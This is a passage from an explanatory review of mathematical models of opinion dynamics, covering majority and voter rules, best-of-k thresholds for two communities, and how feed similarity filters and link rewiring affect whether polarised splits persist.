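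Castellano and Pastor-Satorras explain where the two camps come from in *Zero temperature Glauber dynamics on complex networks*. If opinions are split evenly and at random across a well-connected network, most people who share an opinion are linked in one giant cluster. After a short time, nearly everyone agrees with most of her neighbours. One cluster then usually absorbs the other, but sometimes both persist. A simpler theory, which treats each person's opinion as unrelated to her neighbours' opinions, wrongly predicts that every population will agree.

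Castellano and Pastor-Satorras studied networks in which a few people have very many links, as on most platforms. These hubs made little difference to whether populations got stuck. When the minimum number of links per person was fixed, the share of trapped runs fell and then rose as networks grew. The random networks in the earlier comparison showed a similar dip, which nobody has fully explained.

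### How many links are enough?

More links per person make agreement more likely. *Order-disorder transition in the zero-temperature Ising model on random graphs* (Pournaki, Olbrich and colleagues, 2022) simulated random networks of 1,000 to 100,000 people, with 100,000 runs for each combination of size and average number of links per person. Large networks usually ended close to unanimous or close to evenly split. The average number of links at which unanimity became usual grew at least as fast as the logarithm of the population. The result held whether people whose neighbours were evenly split always switched, tossed a coin or kept their opinion.

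If the threshold grew exactly as the natural logarithm of network size, a network a thousand times larger would need only about seven more links per person. A platform whose users follow hundreds of accounts at random would then be far from freezing. But freezing depends on how many people influence a user, which may be much smaller than the number she follows. A feed that shows her the same eight friends every day gives her eight effective links. If it instead shows her eight different people each time, her opinion updates by a best-of-k rule, and the random variation between samples can break a stalemate.

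The arrangement of links matters as well as their number. In *Zero Temperature Dynamics of Ising Systems on Hypercubes*, Chen, Machta and colleagues (2025) studied the hypercube, a network we can picture as one person for each possible set of answers to d yes-or-no questions, with links between people who differ on exactly one answer. With 17 questions, there are 131,072 people with 17 links each. That should be enough links for everyone in a random network of that size to agree in most runs, but on the hypercube the chance of unanimity falls exponentially as d increases.

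This happens because overlapping groups can resist outside opinion. For example, 512 people share any given set of answers to eight of the 17 questions. Each has nine links inside the group and eight outside, so once the group agrees, its opinion can never change. The hypercube contains a huge number of such groups, and none of them is a separate community in the usual sense. If people choose their friends by similarity on many traits, their network may resemble the hypercube more than a random network.

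All of these results assume that opinions start evenly divided. When one opinion has a lead, the largest camps rarely reach a stalemate. On the square grid, the lead needed to avoid stripes shrinks as the grid grows, and on a very large grid even a slight lead is enough. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras started some networks with 51% of people at +1, and the time for one opinion to become dominant stopped increasing with network size once the networks were large enough.

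Mathematicians have proved a related result for networks where everyone has the same number of randomly chosen links. *Rapid phase ordering for Ising and Potts dynamics on random regular graphs* (2025) shows that, at low noise, if one opinion starts with a clear lead, the population settles on it, and the number of updates needed per person grows only logarithmically with population size. *Improved rapid phase ordering for Ising dynamics on random regular graphs* (2026) covers higher noise, within a constant factor of the level at which order disappears. Both require an initial lead that does not shrink towards zero as the network grows. Stalemates between two halves of a random network are therefore mainly a risk when opinion is closely divided.

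### The voter rule always reaches agreement, eventually

The voter rule never gets trapped on a finite connected network, but it can take extremely long to reach consensus. When everyone is linked to everyone else, consensus typically takes N/2 updates per person, where N is the number of people, according to *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks*. For a million people who each update once a day, this is almost 1,400 years. The majority rule on the same network, starting from a 60–40 division, would eliminate the minority in about 13 days.

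Under the voter rule, disagreement persists during this wait instead of steadily declining. In unfinished runs, about a third of links still join people who disagree, until a chance fluctuation brings everyone to one opinion. Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel found the same pattern of a long-lived mixture followed by sudden agreement in *Voter model dynamics in complex networks*. Hubs shorten the wait, which grows roughly as N^0.88 instead of N, while the average number of links makes no difference.

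For a large platform, then, the distinction between "always agrees" and "sometimes freezes" may matter little in practice. But the two rules leave different kinds of disagreement. Under the voter rule individuals keep changing their opinions, whereas in a population trapped by the majority rule nearly everyone's opinion is permanently fixed.

### Small groups that hold out

Häggström (2002) proved in *Zero-temperature dynamics for the ferromagnetic Ising model on random graphs* that the majority rule fails to reach unanimity on very large random networks, whatever the average number of links per node. This is compatible with the finding that a few more links are enough to reach unanimity, because Häggström holds the average fixed while the network grows without limit.

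A small example shows why some disagreement must remain. Suppose Ann has three links, two of them to friends who have no other links. If Ann and these two friends start at +1, she has two allies and at most one opponent, so none of the three will ever switch. A large enough network will contain one such trio that starts at +1 and another that starts at −1, so it can't become unanimous. A random network of a million people contains about 19 of these trios if people average five links each, but with an average of ten, a network would need more than 20 billion people to contain one. These trios also leave only a few dissenters, far fewer than in a population split in half.

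*Zero-temperature stochastic Ising model on one-dimensional quasi-transitive graphs* (De Santis, 2026) gives an exact criterion for whether any opinions settle in a family of infinite networks that repeat the same pattern along a line. A finite group is "stable" if every member has more links inside it than outside. Ann's trio is stable, and so is a group of five mutual friends if none of them has more than three links to outsiders. If the network contains no stable groups and opinions start evenly divided, everyone changes opinion infinitely often. If it contains stable groups, either everyone eventually settles or some people settle while others between them keep switching.

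De Santis also proves that an algorithm can distinguish these cases in a finite number of steps. To find stable groups, it places −1 on the left half of the line and +1 on the right, then checks whether the boundary can advance without ever increasing disagreement. If the boundary gets stuck, the network contains a stable group. The algorithm relies on the repeating pattern, so it would not work directly on a real social network.

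When stable groups exist, a lead for one side does not remove every dissenter. On an infinite line, even if 99% of people start at +1, some stable groups start entirely at −1 by chance and never change. A lead can therefore prevent a large random network from splitting into two halves but still leave small groups of dissenters.

### Several beliefs in one head

A division can freeze even when everybody sees everybody else. The majority rule on a fully linked network always leads to unanimity if each person has one opinion. But *Equilibrium and dynamics of a three-state opinion model on a network of networks* (Ferri, Díaz-Guilera and Sayama, 2026) models 10,000 people who each have between four and ten beliefs, which can be positive, negative or neutral. People are influenced by everyone else's position on the same topic, and also prefer their own beliefs to fit together.

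When neutral beliefs strongly reinforced one another, everyone became neutral. When they did not reinforce one another, and each person's beliefs were either all linked to one another or all linked to one central belief, the population split into two opposed factions, and people within each faction held the same position on every topic. Some people whose beliefs were linked in a ring ended up with permanently contradictory views instead.

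Under the model's weights, a faction holds because each person's beliefs form a stable group, supporting one another more strongly than society opposes them. When a person's beliefs are all linked and all positive, her other beliefs pull each one towards +1 with a total strength of 1. The pull from society equals the difference between the shares of people on each side. If 90% oppose her on a topic and 10% agree, that pull is 0.8, which is less than 1, so she keeps her belief.

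This outcome depends on assuming that consistency and social influence have equal weight. If social influence counted twice as much, she would change her opinion once more than three quarters of people disagreed with her. But where consistency is strong enough to keep the factions apart, showing people more posts from the other side would not end the split, because everyone in this model already sees both sides in full.

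## How many posts must a user weigh before two communities stay split?

Two communities can stay opposed even when one opinion has a clear lead, which on a network without communities would usually prevent a lasting stalemate between two large camps. Whether they do depends on how much of what users see comes from the other community and on how many posts users weigh before changing their opinion. If users copy one post at a time, any contact between the communities eventually ends the split, but it can survive a fair amount of contact if they weigh several.

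### Thresholds for two and three posts

*Majority Model on a network with communities*, an early study, modelled two groups joined by people who belonged to both. Below a critical amount of overlap the groups could hold opposite opinions, and above it they always agreed. Shimizu and Shiraga (2019), in *Phase Transitions of Best-of-Two and Best-of-Three on Stochastic Block Models*, proved exactly where the boundary between staying split and agreeing lies when users weigh two or three posts. Their network has two communities of n users each, and all users update simultaneously in each round. Under best-of-two, a user samples two neighbours at random and keeps her current opinion unless both oppose it, so her own opinion acts as a third vote.

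The threshold is r = 1/7 ≈ 0.143 for best-of-three and r = √5 − 2 ≈ 0.236 for best-of-two. For the split to end, the other community must supply more than 12.5% of the posts a user sees under best-of-three, or more than 19.1% under best-of-two.

Above the threshold, the population becomes unanimous from any start in which one opinion leads by a fixed fraction of the population. The number of rounds is at most a constant times

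log log n + log n / log(np),

where np is the typical number of links a user has inside her community. For communities of a million people with 1,000 such links each, the expression is about 5, although the theorem leaves the constant unspecified. Below the threshold, some starts need at least e^(Cn) rounds, where C is a positive constant. Doubling the size of the communities squares this minimum.

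Suppose that 70% of one community and 35% of the other hold +1, so +1 leads 52.5% to 47.5% overall. As in the earlier example of two communities of 1,000, let r = 0.2, so one post in six comes from the other side. If the communities are large enough for chance to average out, best-of-three brings +1 to 99.7% of the first community and 98% of the second within ten rounds. Now suppose the feed shows posts from a user's own community twice as often, while everyone's links and initial opinions stay the same. This lowers the effective r to 0.1, so one post in eleven comes from the other side. After ten rounds, +1 has 97% of the first community but only 11% of the second, and the shares eventually settle at about 95.5% and 4.5%.

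The delay is surprising because weighing more neighbours normally speeds up agreement. Kang and Rivera (2019), in *Best-of-Three Voting on Dense Graphs*, note that best-of-three converges much faster than copying one neighbour. Shimizu and Shiraga believe their two-community networks are the first nontrivial ones on which sampling several neighbours is exponentially slower.

### Where one-seventh comes from

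The threshold follows from two equations and a test of stability. Consider a symmetrical split in which a share a of the first community holds +1 and the same share of the second holds −1. Since a fraction r/(1 + r) of the posts a user sees comes from the other community, the chance that a sampled post supports the opinion prevailing in her own is

x = (a + r(1 − a))/(1 + r).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives a simpler form:

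x − ½ = s(a − ½), where s = (1 − r)/(1 + r).

The number s measures how separate the two communities' feeds are. It equals 1 if neither community ever sees the other's posts, and 0 if the feeds mix posts from both evenly.

For best-of-three, the formula from the ten-neighbour example gives the chance that a user holds her community's opinion after an update:

f(x) = 3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³.

The split stays the same from one round to the next if a = f(x). When r = 0.1, s is about 0.82, and the two equations give a ≈ 0.955 and x ≈ 0.873. The example above settled into this state.

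A split that reproduces itself may still be fragile. Suppose a small extra share ε of both communities moves to +1. The share of posts favouring +1 in both communities' feeds then also rises by ε, and after the next update the extra share is f′(x) times ε, where f′ is the slope of f. If f′(x) is below 1, the disturbance shrinks every round and the split recovers. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows until one opinion takes over both communities. A disturbance that moves the communities in opposite directions is multiplied by the smaller factor s f′(x), so a shared disturbance breaks the split first.

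The split therefore loses its stability where f′(x) = 1:

1. The slope is f′(x) = 6x(1 − x). Setting it equal to 1 gives x = ½ + 1/(2√3) ≈ 0.789.
2. The share of each community that holds its own opinion is then a = f(0.789) ≈ 0.885.
3. From the first equation, s = (0.789 − 0.5)/(0.885 − 0.5) = 0.75.
4. Solving for r gives r = (1 − 0.75)/(1 + 0.75) = 1/7.

Between r = 1/7 and r = 1/5, a split can still persist if the two sides balance perfectly, but any overall lead grows until it destroys the split. Above r = 1/5, the two equations have no split solution.

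The collapse at 1/7 is abrupt. As contact increases from zero to this threshold, the share of each community that holds its own opinion falls only from 100% to 88.5%. With slightly more contact, the split disappears. The level of disagreement alone therefore gives little warning of the collapse.

### Larger samples need more contact

The same calculation works for any odd number k of posts, where f(x) is now the chance that a majority of the k posts support the user's community. Shimizu and Shiraga proved the k = 3 threshold in the table below. The figures for k = 5 to k = 101 are calculations by the same method, not published theorems.

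| Posts weighed (k) | Threshold r | Share of posts from the other community above which the split dissolves | Share of each community holding its own opinion at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | any share above 0 | no stable split |
| 3 | 0.143 | 12.5% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 0.220 | 18.1% | 90.6% |
| 7 | 0.273 | 21.4% | 91.9% |
| 9 | 0.312 | 23.8% | 92.8% |
| 21 | 0.443 | 30.7% | 95.3% |
| 101 | 0.652 | 39.5% | 98.0% |
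| All neighbours | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The last row restates the earlier condition for a frozen state. The thresholds approach that condition slowly as users weigh more posts, and even at 101 posts the threshold still differs noticeably from the one for the full majority rule.

Part of the calculation for larger k rests on a theorem. Shimizu and Shiraga prove that a split that passes the stability test lasts exponentially long under a wide class of rules, including best-of-k for any fixed k. They have not shown, beyond k = 3, that every start with a substantial lead reaches unanimity quickly above the threshold. *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models* (2020) found a similar pattern in a different setting, where an outside influence pushes against an initial majority. When users copied one neighbour, any amount of bias could overturn the majority, but the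 critical amount approached one half as k grew.

In the first row, the split between the communities dissolves, but both opinions can persist inside each community for a long time. When users copy one post at a time (the voter rule), the difference between the communities shrinks by the factor s in each round. With r = 0.01, it halves about every 35 rounds. Yerlanov, Kilpatrick and Rodríguez (2026), in *Modularity, asymmetry, and polarization shape consensus speed in the voter model*, studied a version in which two users meet and each may adopt the other's opinion. The two communities soon held +1 in equal proportions, but took much longer to settle on one opinion. The amount of contact between them had little effect on this slow stage unless they were almost disconnected. *Voter model on networks partitioned into two cliques of arbitrary sizes* (2019) likewise reports that the average time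 to unanimity is proportional to the population unless links between the cliques are extremely sparse.

### When posts are tied

Even samples depend on what users do when their posts are evenly divided. If a user samples two posts and tosses a coin when they disagree, she adopts +1 with probability

x² + ½ · 2x(1 − x) = x,

which is exactly the chance under the voter rule. No split survives in that case. If she keeps her opinion on a tie, she follows the best-of-two rule of Shimizu and Shiraga, and the split lasts until the other community supplies 19.1% of what she sees. This is more than the 12.5% for best-of-three, because her own opinion always counts as one of the three votes and is likelier than a sampled post to match her community's.

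Keeping an opinion on a tie can therefore make a split last where it would otherwise dissolve, whereas inattention only slows the process and does not change the threshold.

In *Q-neighbor Ising model on a polarized network*, Chmiel and Sienkiewicz (2023) found that the threshold does not always rise with the number of posts. They simulated two fully linked groups with some members in common. The shared members saw everyone, while the rest saw only their own group. The first group started at +1, the second at −1, and the shared members at random.

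When users weighed three neighbours, the split collapsed once about 23% of each group's members belonged to both groups. This threshold was 12% for four neighbours, 31% for five and about 40% for fifteen. It fell for somewhat larger samples, then climbed towards 50%. Ties help explain the low threshold for four, since tied users in this model always switch, which weakens a split. Ties cannot explain the later dip, because it also appeared when users weighed an odd number of neighbours. Chmiel and Sienkiewicz suspect that the dip comes from the uniformity of their network and might disappear if people had different numbers of contacts or weighed different numbers of opinions.

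So the steady rise in the table applies to communities connected by many scattered links. When a small group of people connects two communities, showing users more posts at once could strengthen or weaken a split, depending on how many posts they already weigh.

### What this means for the design of a feed

The relevant k is the number of posts behind one change of opinion, and it may depend on how a feed presents posts. Suppose a platform adds the line "most of the people you follow support the strike". A user who relies on it weighs all her contacts at once, as in the majority rule, and a split can then last until almost half of her contacts belong to the other community. A block of several posts on the same topic might have a similar but weaker effect. Showing posts one at a time moves the system towards k = 1 only if users respond to each post separately. Someone who watches ten short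 videos in a row may still form her view from all ten.

When r = 0.2, 16.7% of the posts a user sees come from the other community. This is enough to dissolve the split if users weigh three posts, but not if they weigh five. If a redesign that groups posts by topic led users to weigh five posts instead of three, it could therefore freeze the split without changing which accounts they see or how often. To offset this, the platform would have to raise the share of posts from the other community above 18.1%, through ranking weights, follow suggestions or randomly inserted posts.

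The summary in this example freezes the split even if it reports the opinions of a user's contacts accurately, because most of those contacts belong to her own community. A summary of opinion across the whole platform would instead show both communities the same majority, and users who followed it would all adopt the same opinion.

The hashtag experiments suggest that k is above 1 for political content, but they don't show whether users weigh three posts or seven. The threshold is 12.5% for three posts and 21.4% for seven, so a platform could measure its cross-exposure precisely and still not know which side of the threshold it was on. The direction of the effect is easier to defend than any particular number, provided that people move towards the opinions they see.

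### A split that lasts may still be unlikely to form

The thresholds show how much contact between communities an existing split can survive. Cruciani, Natale and Scornavacca (2018), in *Distributed Community Detection via Metastability of the 2-Choices Dynamics*, asked whether a split can arise from random opinions. They applied the best-of-two rule, which they call 2-choices, to two communities of equal size. Every user has the same total number of links and the same number of links to the other community, and a coin toss sets each user's starting opinion.

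In a community of n people, the coin tosses typically give one opinion a lead of about √n people, or about 1,000 in a million. The two communities may lean towards the same opinion or opposite ones. Cruciani and colleagues show that if the leads are opposite and large enough, each grows by at least one-sixteenth per round in its early stages. Within a number of rounds proportional to log n, each community is nearly unanimous, and the two disagree. The probability of this outcome does not shrink to zero as the communities grow. With high probability, the split then lasts at least n^k rounds for any fixed k, although the whole population must eventually become unanimous. A few users keep changing their opinions throughout, so the split is metastable and never completely frozen.

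The proof applies only when links between the two communities make up at most a constant multiple of 1/√n of all links, which is on the order of one in a thousand for communities of a million. This is far below the 19.1% at which an existing split dissolves. Cruciani and colleagues say that denser contact would need a different method of proof.

Splits should also be rarer when contact is denser. Near an even division, each round of best-of-three multiplies a lead that both communities share by 1.5, but multiplies the difference between them by only 1.5s, which is 1.23 when r = 0.1. After 17 rounds at these rates, a shared lead has grown nearly 1,000-fold and a difference only about 32-fold. If a large population starts with opinions set by coin tosses, both communities will therefore usually settle on the same opinion, even though a split would have lasted if it had formed. Shimizu and Shiraga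 leave the exact probability of reaching a split as an open problem.

Real communities rarely start with random opinions. A farming region and a nearby city may lean in opposite directions on a new fuel tax before anyone posts about it. In the earlier example, starting shares of 70% and 35% were enough to produce a lasting split at r = 0.1. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how a feed preserves and sharpens an existing division than how it creates one.

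### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption of simultaneous updates matters little for the threshold. In *Coexistence of opposite opinions in a network with communities*, Lambiotte and Ausloos earlier studied the same kind of network but updated three users at a time. At each step, a user and two of her neighbours all adopt the majority opinion among the three. The split became unstable at r ≈ 0.155, close to 1/7, with about 85% of each community still holding its own opinion. The calculation was not rigorous, but it agreed with simulations of 10,000 users who each had about 50 links inside their community. *Dynamics of Majority Rule on Hypergraphs* (2021) found the same kind of transition when people interact in groups and each group adopts its majority opinion.

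The number of links matters more. The theorems require it to grow faster than log n, so that nearly everyone sees close to the average mix of posts. With fewer links, the mix varies more by chance from user to user. If users average 50 links inside their community and 40 across, about one in seven has more links across than inside. Under the majority rule these users would switch first, and others might follow, so the split could dissolve well before the other community supplied 50% of posts.

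The thresholds also apply only to a feed that keeps selecting different posts from a large pool. If the feed always shows posts from the same few friends, small groups can keep their opinion indefinitely, as they do on sparse random networks.

Whether two communities stay split can depend on their relative sizes. Suppose one has 1,000 members and the other 3,000, with r = 0.1. Outsiders then supply 23% of the posts that members of the small community see, but only 3% of those that members of the large one see. Under the best-of-three equations, the small community can keep its opinion against a unanimous large one only if outsiders supply at most one-ninth (11.1%) of the posts its members see. It would therefore give way, although two equal communities with the same r would stay split.

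A small community can sometimes convert a larger one. *Phase Transition of the 2-Choices Dynamics on Core-Periphery Networks* (2018) considers a small, densely connected core that starts with a different opinion from everyone else. Either the core's opinion spreads to almost everyone or the two opinions coexist for a long time, depending on how the core and the rest are connected. A single measure of those connections predicted the outcome most of the time on several real networks. The core usually won even when it had no more links in total than the rest.

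In all these results, the network stays fixed while opinions change. Many feeds respond to what users currently think, so they can alter r as a split develops. *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models* (2026) drops the fixed network. Its two communities are the current holders of each opinion, and the model draws new links between them before every update.

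## What happens when the feed hides disagreement or suggests like-minded accounts?

The thresholds for two communities assume a fixed cross-exposure ratio. A ranked feed can change that ratio in response to users' opinions, by showing them fewer posts they disagree with or suggesting accounts that share their views. Hiding disagreement makes a split harder to dissolve under every rule considered so far if there is no noise. Once noise is added, it can have opposite effects depending on how users weigh what they see.

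### Why ranking by engagement may favour similarity

*Feed for Good?* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024) models a platform that profits from every post a user reads. Each user has a private, imperfect estimate of some fact, such as how well a vaccine works, and posts it. Users enjoy reading posts but dislike disagreement, and after each post, a user is more likely to keep scrolling the more she has enjoyed the feed so far. The platform doesn't know anyone's estimate, but it has learned from past behaviour how closely each pair of users tends to agree.

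The platform can keep her scrolling only by reducing the disagreement she meets. It therefore ranks every other user j by the expected squared gap between j's estimate and hers,

σ_ii + σ_jj − 2σ_ij,

where σ_ii and σ_jj are the variances of the two estimates and σ_ij is their covariance. If all estimates are equally precise, this is a ranking by similarity alone. As the platform grows, it finds closer and closer copies of each user, until she learns almost nothing from her feed.

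Risco and Lleonart-Anguix also argue that users would prefer more variety than the platform gives them, even if they didn't care about learning. This is doubtful because their formula for the disagreement a user expects leaves out her own uncertainty about the fact. If the formula included that uncertainty, she and the platform would rank posts in the same order.

The ranking by similarity doesn't require that step, but it does assume that disagreement drives people away. Some feeds also reward furious replies, so ranking by engagement will plausibly, but not certainly, filter out disagreement.

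### What the filter does to one user

Peralta, Neri and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure on coexistence, consensus*, represent such a feed with a single number. The similarity filter b is the probability that the feed hides a neighbour who currently disagrees with the user. If a share x of her neighbours disagree with her, the feed leaves (1 − b)x of them visible, out of a visible total of 1 − bx. The opposing share she sees is therefore

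(1 − b)x / (1 − bx).

For the user with six opponents among her ten neighbours, a filter of b = 0.5 hides three of the six on average, leaving three opponents and four allies. Her chance of switching under the voter rule falls from 0.60 to about 0.43, and under the majority rule she no longer switches. Giving agreeable posts double weight has the same effect. In general, a filter of b is equivalent to multiplying the weight of agreeable posts by 1/(1 − b), which is a factor of five at b = 0.8. A platform could therefore produce the effect of a strong similarity filter through weighting alone, without hiding any posts.

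With only ten neighbours, chance matters too. If the feed decides at random, at each update, whether to hide each opponent, it will sometimes leave five or six visible. A user who follows the visible majority and tosses a coin to break ties would still switch in about 23% of updates. With 100 neighbours in the same proportions, they would switch in about 0.5%. The calculations below assume so many neighbours that this variation disappears.

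### Copying under a filter

To follow a whole population, let ρ be the share of users who hold +1, and let f(x) be the chance that a user switches when a share x of what she sees opposes her. In a well-mixed population, Peralta and colleagues' rate equation is

dρ/dt = (1 − ρ) f((1 − b)ρ / (1 − bρ)) − ρ f((1 − b)(1 − ρ) / (1 − b(1 − ρ))).

The first term counts users who switch from −1 to +1, and the second counts those who switch back.

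Under the voter rule without noise, f(x) = x. Suppose 60% of users hold +1. Without a filter, equal shares of the population switch in each direction, since 40% × 0.60 = 60% × 0.40. With b = 0.5, users at −1 see an opposing share of 0.43, while users at +1 see 0.25. In a round of updates, 17.1% of the population switches to +1 and 15.0% switches to −1, so the majority gains about two percentage points.

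The filter helps the larger side because it works best against small minorities. When opponents are rare, hiding half of them nearly halves their share of the feed, but when they are common, hiding half also makes the feed much shorter, so their share falls by a smaller proportion.

A well-mixed population therefore drifts towards unanimity, whereas under plain copying the share of users holding each opinion would only fluctuate at random. In a population with two communities, each user responds to the majority in her own feed, which may differ from the overall majority. Each community can then drift towards its own opinion, so copying can sustain a split with the filter but not without it.

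How strong must the filter be? Let c be the share of a user's links that lead to the other community, so c = r/(1 + r) for equal communities. Applying the stability test used for best-of-three to Peralta and colleagues' two-community equations gives a simple condition. Under the voter rule without noise, a split persists if

b > 6c − 4c².

To sustain the split at r = 0.1, where one link in eleven crosses between the communities, the filter must hide just over half of the opposing posts. At r = 0.2, where one link in six crosses, it must hide about 89% of them. If more than 19.1% of links cross, the filter can sustain the split only by hiding every opposing post. The same 19.1% limit applies to best-of-two without a filter.

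The same method gives thresholds for the other rules. The table shows the share of links to the other community above which a split between two equal communities dissolves. The figures for b = 0.5 and b = 0.8 are calculated from the equations, and Peralta and colleagues do not report them.

| Rule, without noise | No filter | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter rule | any share above 0 | 8.9% | 14.8% |
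| Best-of-three | 12.5% | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Majority of all neighbours | 50% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

When users weigh three posts and r = 0.2, for example, a filter of 0.5 would be enough, without any change to users' links, to preserve a split that would otherwise dissolve.

### A majority rule that stops everyone

Under the majority rule, the filter can freeze a population that has no communities. A user at −1 switches only if +1 makes up more than half of what she sees, which requires ρ > 1/(2 − b). A user at +1 switches only if ρ < (1 − b)/(2 − b). Nobody switches when ρ is between these two values.

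At b = 0.5, the frozen range runs from one third to two thirds. A population divided 60–40 would become unanimous after one round of updates without the filter, but the filter makes the division permanent. At b = 0.8, the range widens to between one sixth and five sixths. Outside the frozen range, everyone still adopts the majority opinion.

If users had fewer neighbours, some would see an unusual mix of opinions and switch, so the division could slowly weaken. A frozen population also differs from a split between communities, because supporters of both opinions are mixed together and each sees mainly the posts that agree with her.

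### How noise reverses the effect

Peralta and colleagues studied these rules with noise and found that, under the voter rule without a filter, both opinions always coexist in the long run. Adding a filter makes near-unanimity possible in a mixed population and a lasting split possible in a divided one. In a mixed population, near-unanimity withstands the most noise at b = 2/3. Above that value, users see so few opponents that noise increasingly outweighs influence.

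When noise is low, the majority rule allows both unanimity and a split without a filter. Adding the filter promotes coexistence because, inside the frozen range, nothing in the feed changes anyone's mind. Only noise changes opinions there, and it moves the population towards an even division. With two communities, a strong enough filter can dissolve a split between them in the same way, leaving both opinions common in each, because users who leave their community's opinion by chance no longer see enough of it to return.

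Peralta and colleagues also tested an intermediate rule, in which a user switches with probability x^α apart from noise, the same power law as in the conformity experiments. The filter's effect gradually reverses around α = 2, and the conformity experiments don't settle which direction applies to a real platform. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites Mäs and Bischofberger as similarly concluding that whether personalisation increases polarisation depends largely on the opinion model.

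Peralta and colleagues suggest that encouraging group discussion might reduce polarisation on a platform where most influence passes between pairs. The thresholds in the table are a reason for caution, because at every filter strength shown, a split can survive more contact when users weigh more posts. Group discussion would help only if there were enough noise for the filter to break up majorities instead of preserving them.

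### A test on political blogs

Peralta and colleagues tested whether the equations hold on an irregular network by simulating opinions on the links between 973 American political blogs, 450 liberal and 523 conservative, from around the 2004 presidential election. An average liberal blog has about 32 links to other liberal blogs and 3.4 to conservative ones, so roughly one link in ten connects a liberal blog to a conservative one.

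The simulated blogs followed the voter rule with noise of 0.01 and a strong filter, b = 0.8. The equations predicted a stable split in which 9% of one group and 92% of the other held +1, or nearly the reverse. Simulations that started near enough to a split settled close to these values, and the others reached consensus. The liberal group was slower to settle and easier to disturb, because it was smaller and had relatively more links to the other side.

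This test uses real links but simulated opinions, so the result supports the mathematics but doesn't show that bloggers behave this way. About 10% of the links cross between communities, and at that level the noise-free condition requires the filter strength b to exceed roughly 0.5. Copying with a weak filter would therefore not have sustained the division.

The arrangement of links matters as well as their number. *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2019) finds that filtering may worsen polarisation, but that the organisation of social ties is a key factor. Like-minded users have difficulty forming compact groups where contacts are uncorrelated, especially if some people have far more contacts than others.

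The filter b treats both opinions alike. A filter that hides one side's posts more often than the other's also adds tilt, which can determine which opinion wins.

### Exposure that follows current opinions

In Peralta and colleagues' model, each user's links stay fixed and the feed hides some of them. A feed that draws on the whole platform can also choose each user's sources based on her current opinion. *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models*, by Dumitriu, Juo and Wang, studies an extreme version in which every link is redrawn before each update.

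Among N users, the model links each pair with probability a log N/N if they agree and b′ log N/N if they disagree. The constants a and b′, where a > b′ > 1, set the density of links and are unrelated to the filter b. All users then adopt the majority opinion among their new neighbours, or keep their own if there is a tie.

Suppose +1 starts with the larger share, B/N, and −1 with the smaller, R/N. The time to unanimity depends on the exponent

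I₀ = (√(aR/N) − √(b′B/N))²,

or zero if the first square root is smaller than the second. When +1 has a sufficient lead, the population very probably becomes unanimous within about N^I₀ updates per user. Away from the point where I₀ reaches zero, it also needs about that many. The lead must be much larger than √(N/log N), which is about 270 people in a million.

Take a = 8, b′ = 2 and a 60–40 start. Then

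I₀ = (√3.2 − √1.2)² ≈ 0.48.

For a million users, N^I₀ is about 770. The theorem ignores constants and slowly varying factors. A direct calculation of the average change at each update gives about 400, so the estimate is of the right order. The time depends heavily on the starting division:

| Starting division | I₀ | Approximate updates for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 0.72 | 21,000 |
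| 60–40 | 0.48 | 770 |
| 70–30 | 0.13 | 6 |
| 80–20 | 0 | at most 3 |

At an 80–20 split, the ratio of the camps' sizes reaches a/b′ = 4. A user in the minority then has, on average, as many opponents as allies in her feed, because the other camp's larger size makes up for the lower chance of a link to it. By the theorem, the population then reaches unanimity within three updates, with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows.

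The slower cases depend on chance. With a 60–40 start, a user at −1 sees on average about 44 allies and 17 opponents. She would never switch if those links were permanent, but the model draws new ones each time, so she occasionally sees more opponents than allies and switches. Her next set of links then comes mostly from her new side, so she is unlikely to return. Each user the minority loses makes the next loss slightly more likely, and the minority eventually collapses.

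Redrawing exposure may not by itself explain why waits are manageable here but exponential on fixed networks, because the networks also differ in density. Here each user has a number of links proportional to log N, so a lopsided sample is unusual but possible. With ten times as many links (a = 80 and b′ = 20), I₀ rises to 4.8, and a million users would need roughly 10^29 updates.

*Consensus on Dynamic Stochastic Block Models* (2022) confirms this for dense networks, where each user has links to a fixed fraction of the population. If the lead is well below the critical ratio, the time to unanimity grows exponentially with the population, even when the model redraws every link at every step. If pairs instead keep their links until one of them changes opinion, opinions stop changing. At the same 4 to 1 ratio of link probabilities, a large population that starts at 60–40 would halt without agreement,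 while one that starts slightly beyond 80–20 would become unanimous within three updates.

Real feeds probably lie between these cases. Recommended posts from strangers can change at every log-in, but followed accounts persist even after a platform changes its ranking.

### When users change links instead of opinions

When two connected people disagree, one can adopt the other's opinion, or they can end their connection. Holme and Newman modelled this choice in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions* (2006). At each step, a person is chosen at random. With probability φ, she moves one of her links to someone who shares her opinion; otherwise, she copies a neighbour's opinion. The process ends when every remaining link joins people who agree.

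Holme and Newman gave the population many possible opinions, with about ten initial supporters each. When people had four links on average, most of the population ended up with one opinion if φ was below about 0.458. Above that value, the population broke into many small groups, each with its own opinion and no links to the others. Near the threshold, a small increase in how readily people change their contacts could therefore split the population into such groups.

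Basu and Sly (2015), in *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs*, proved that with two opinions, if people change contacts often enough relative to how often they change opinions, the network quickly separates into two disconnected communities with opposing views. If they change contacts less often, the process lasts longer and the balance of opinion shifts considerably before it ends.

Basu and Sly found this contrast both when people replaced a lost contact with a like-minded one and when they chose the replacement at random from the whole network. Cutting ties with opponents can therefore be enough to separate communities, even without like-minded suggestions. A platform that made its suggestions neutral but left unfollowing and blocking unchanged might still split into two communities. Suggestions do affect the details. *The Evolving Voter Model on Thick Graphs* (2015) reports that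 with random replacements, the rate of contact changes at which the transition occurs depends on how evenly opinion was initially divided.

In these models, people copy one neighbour at a time, so disagreement ends only when one side wins or the links between the two sides disappear. The majority rule allows another outcome. *Coevolution of Glauber-like Ising dynamics and topology* (Mandrà, Fortunato and Castellano, 2009) simulated 50,000 people with an average of ten links each. A person was content if at least a given share of her neighbours agreed with her. Otherwise, she either replaced an opposing contact with a like-minded one or switched her opinion.

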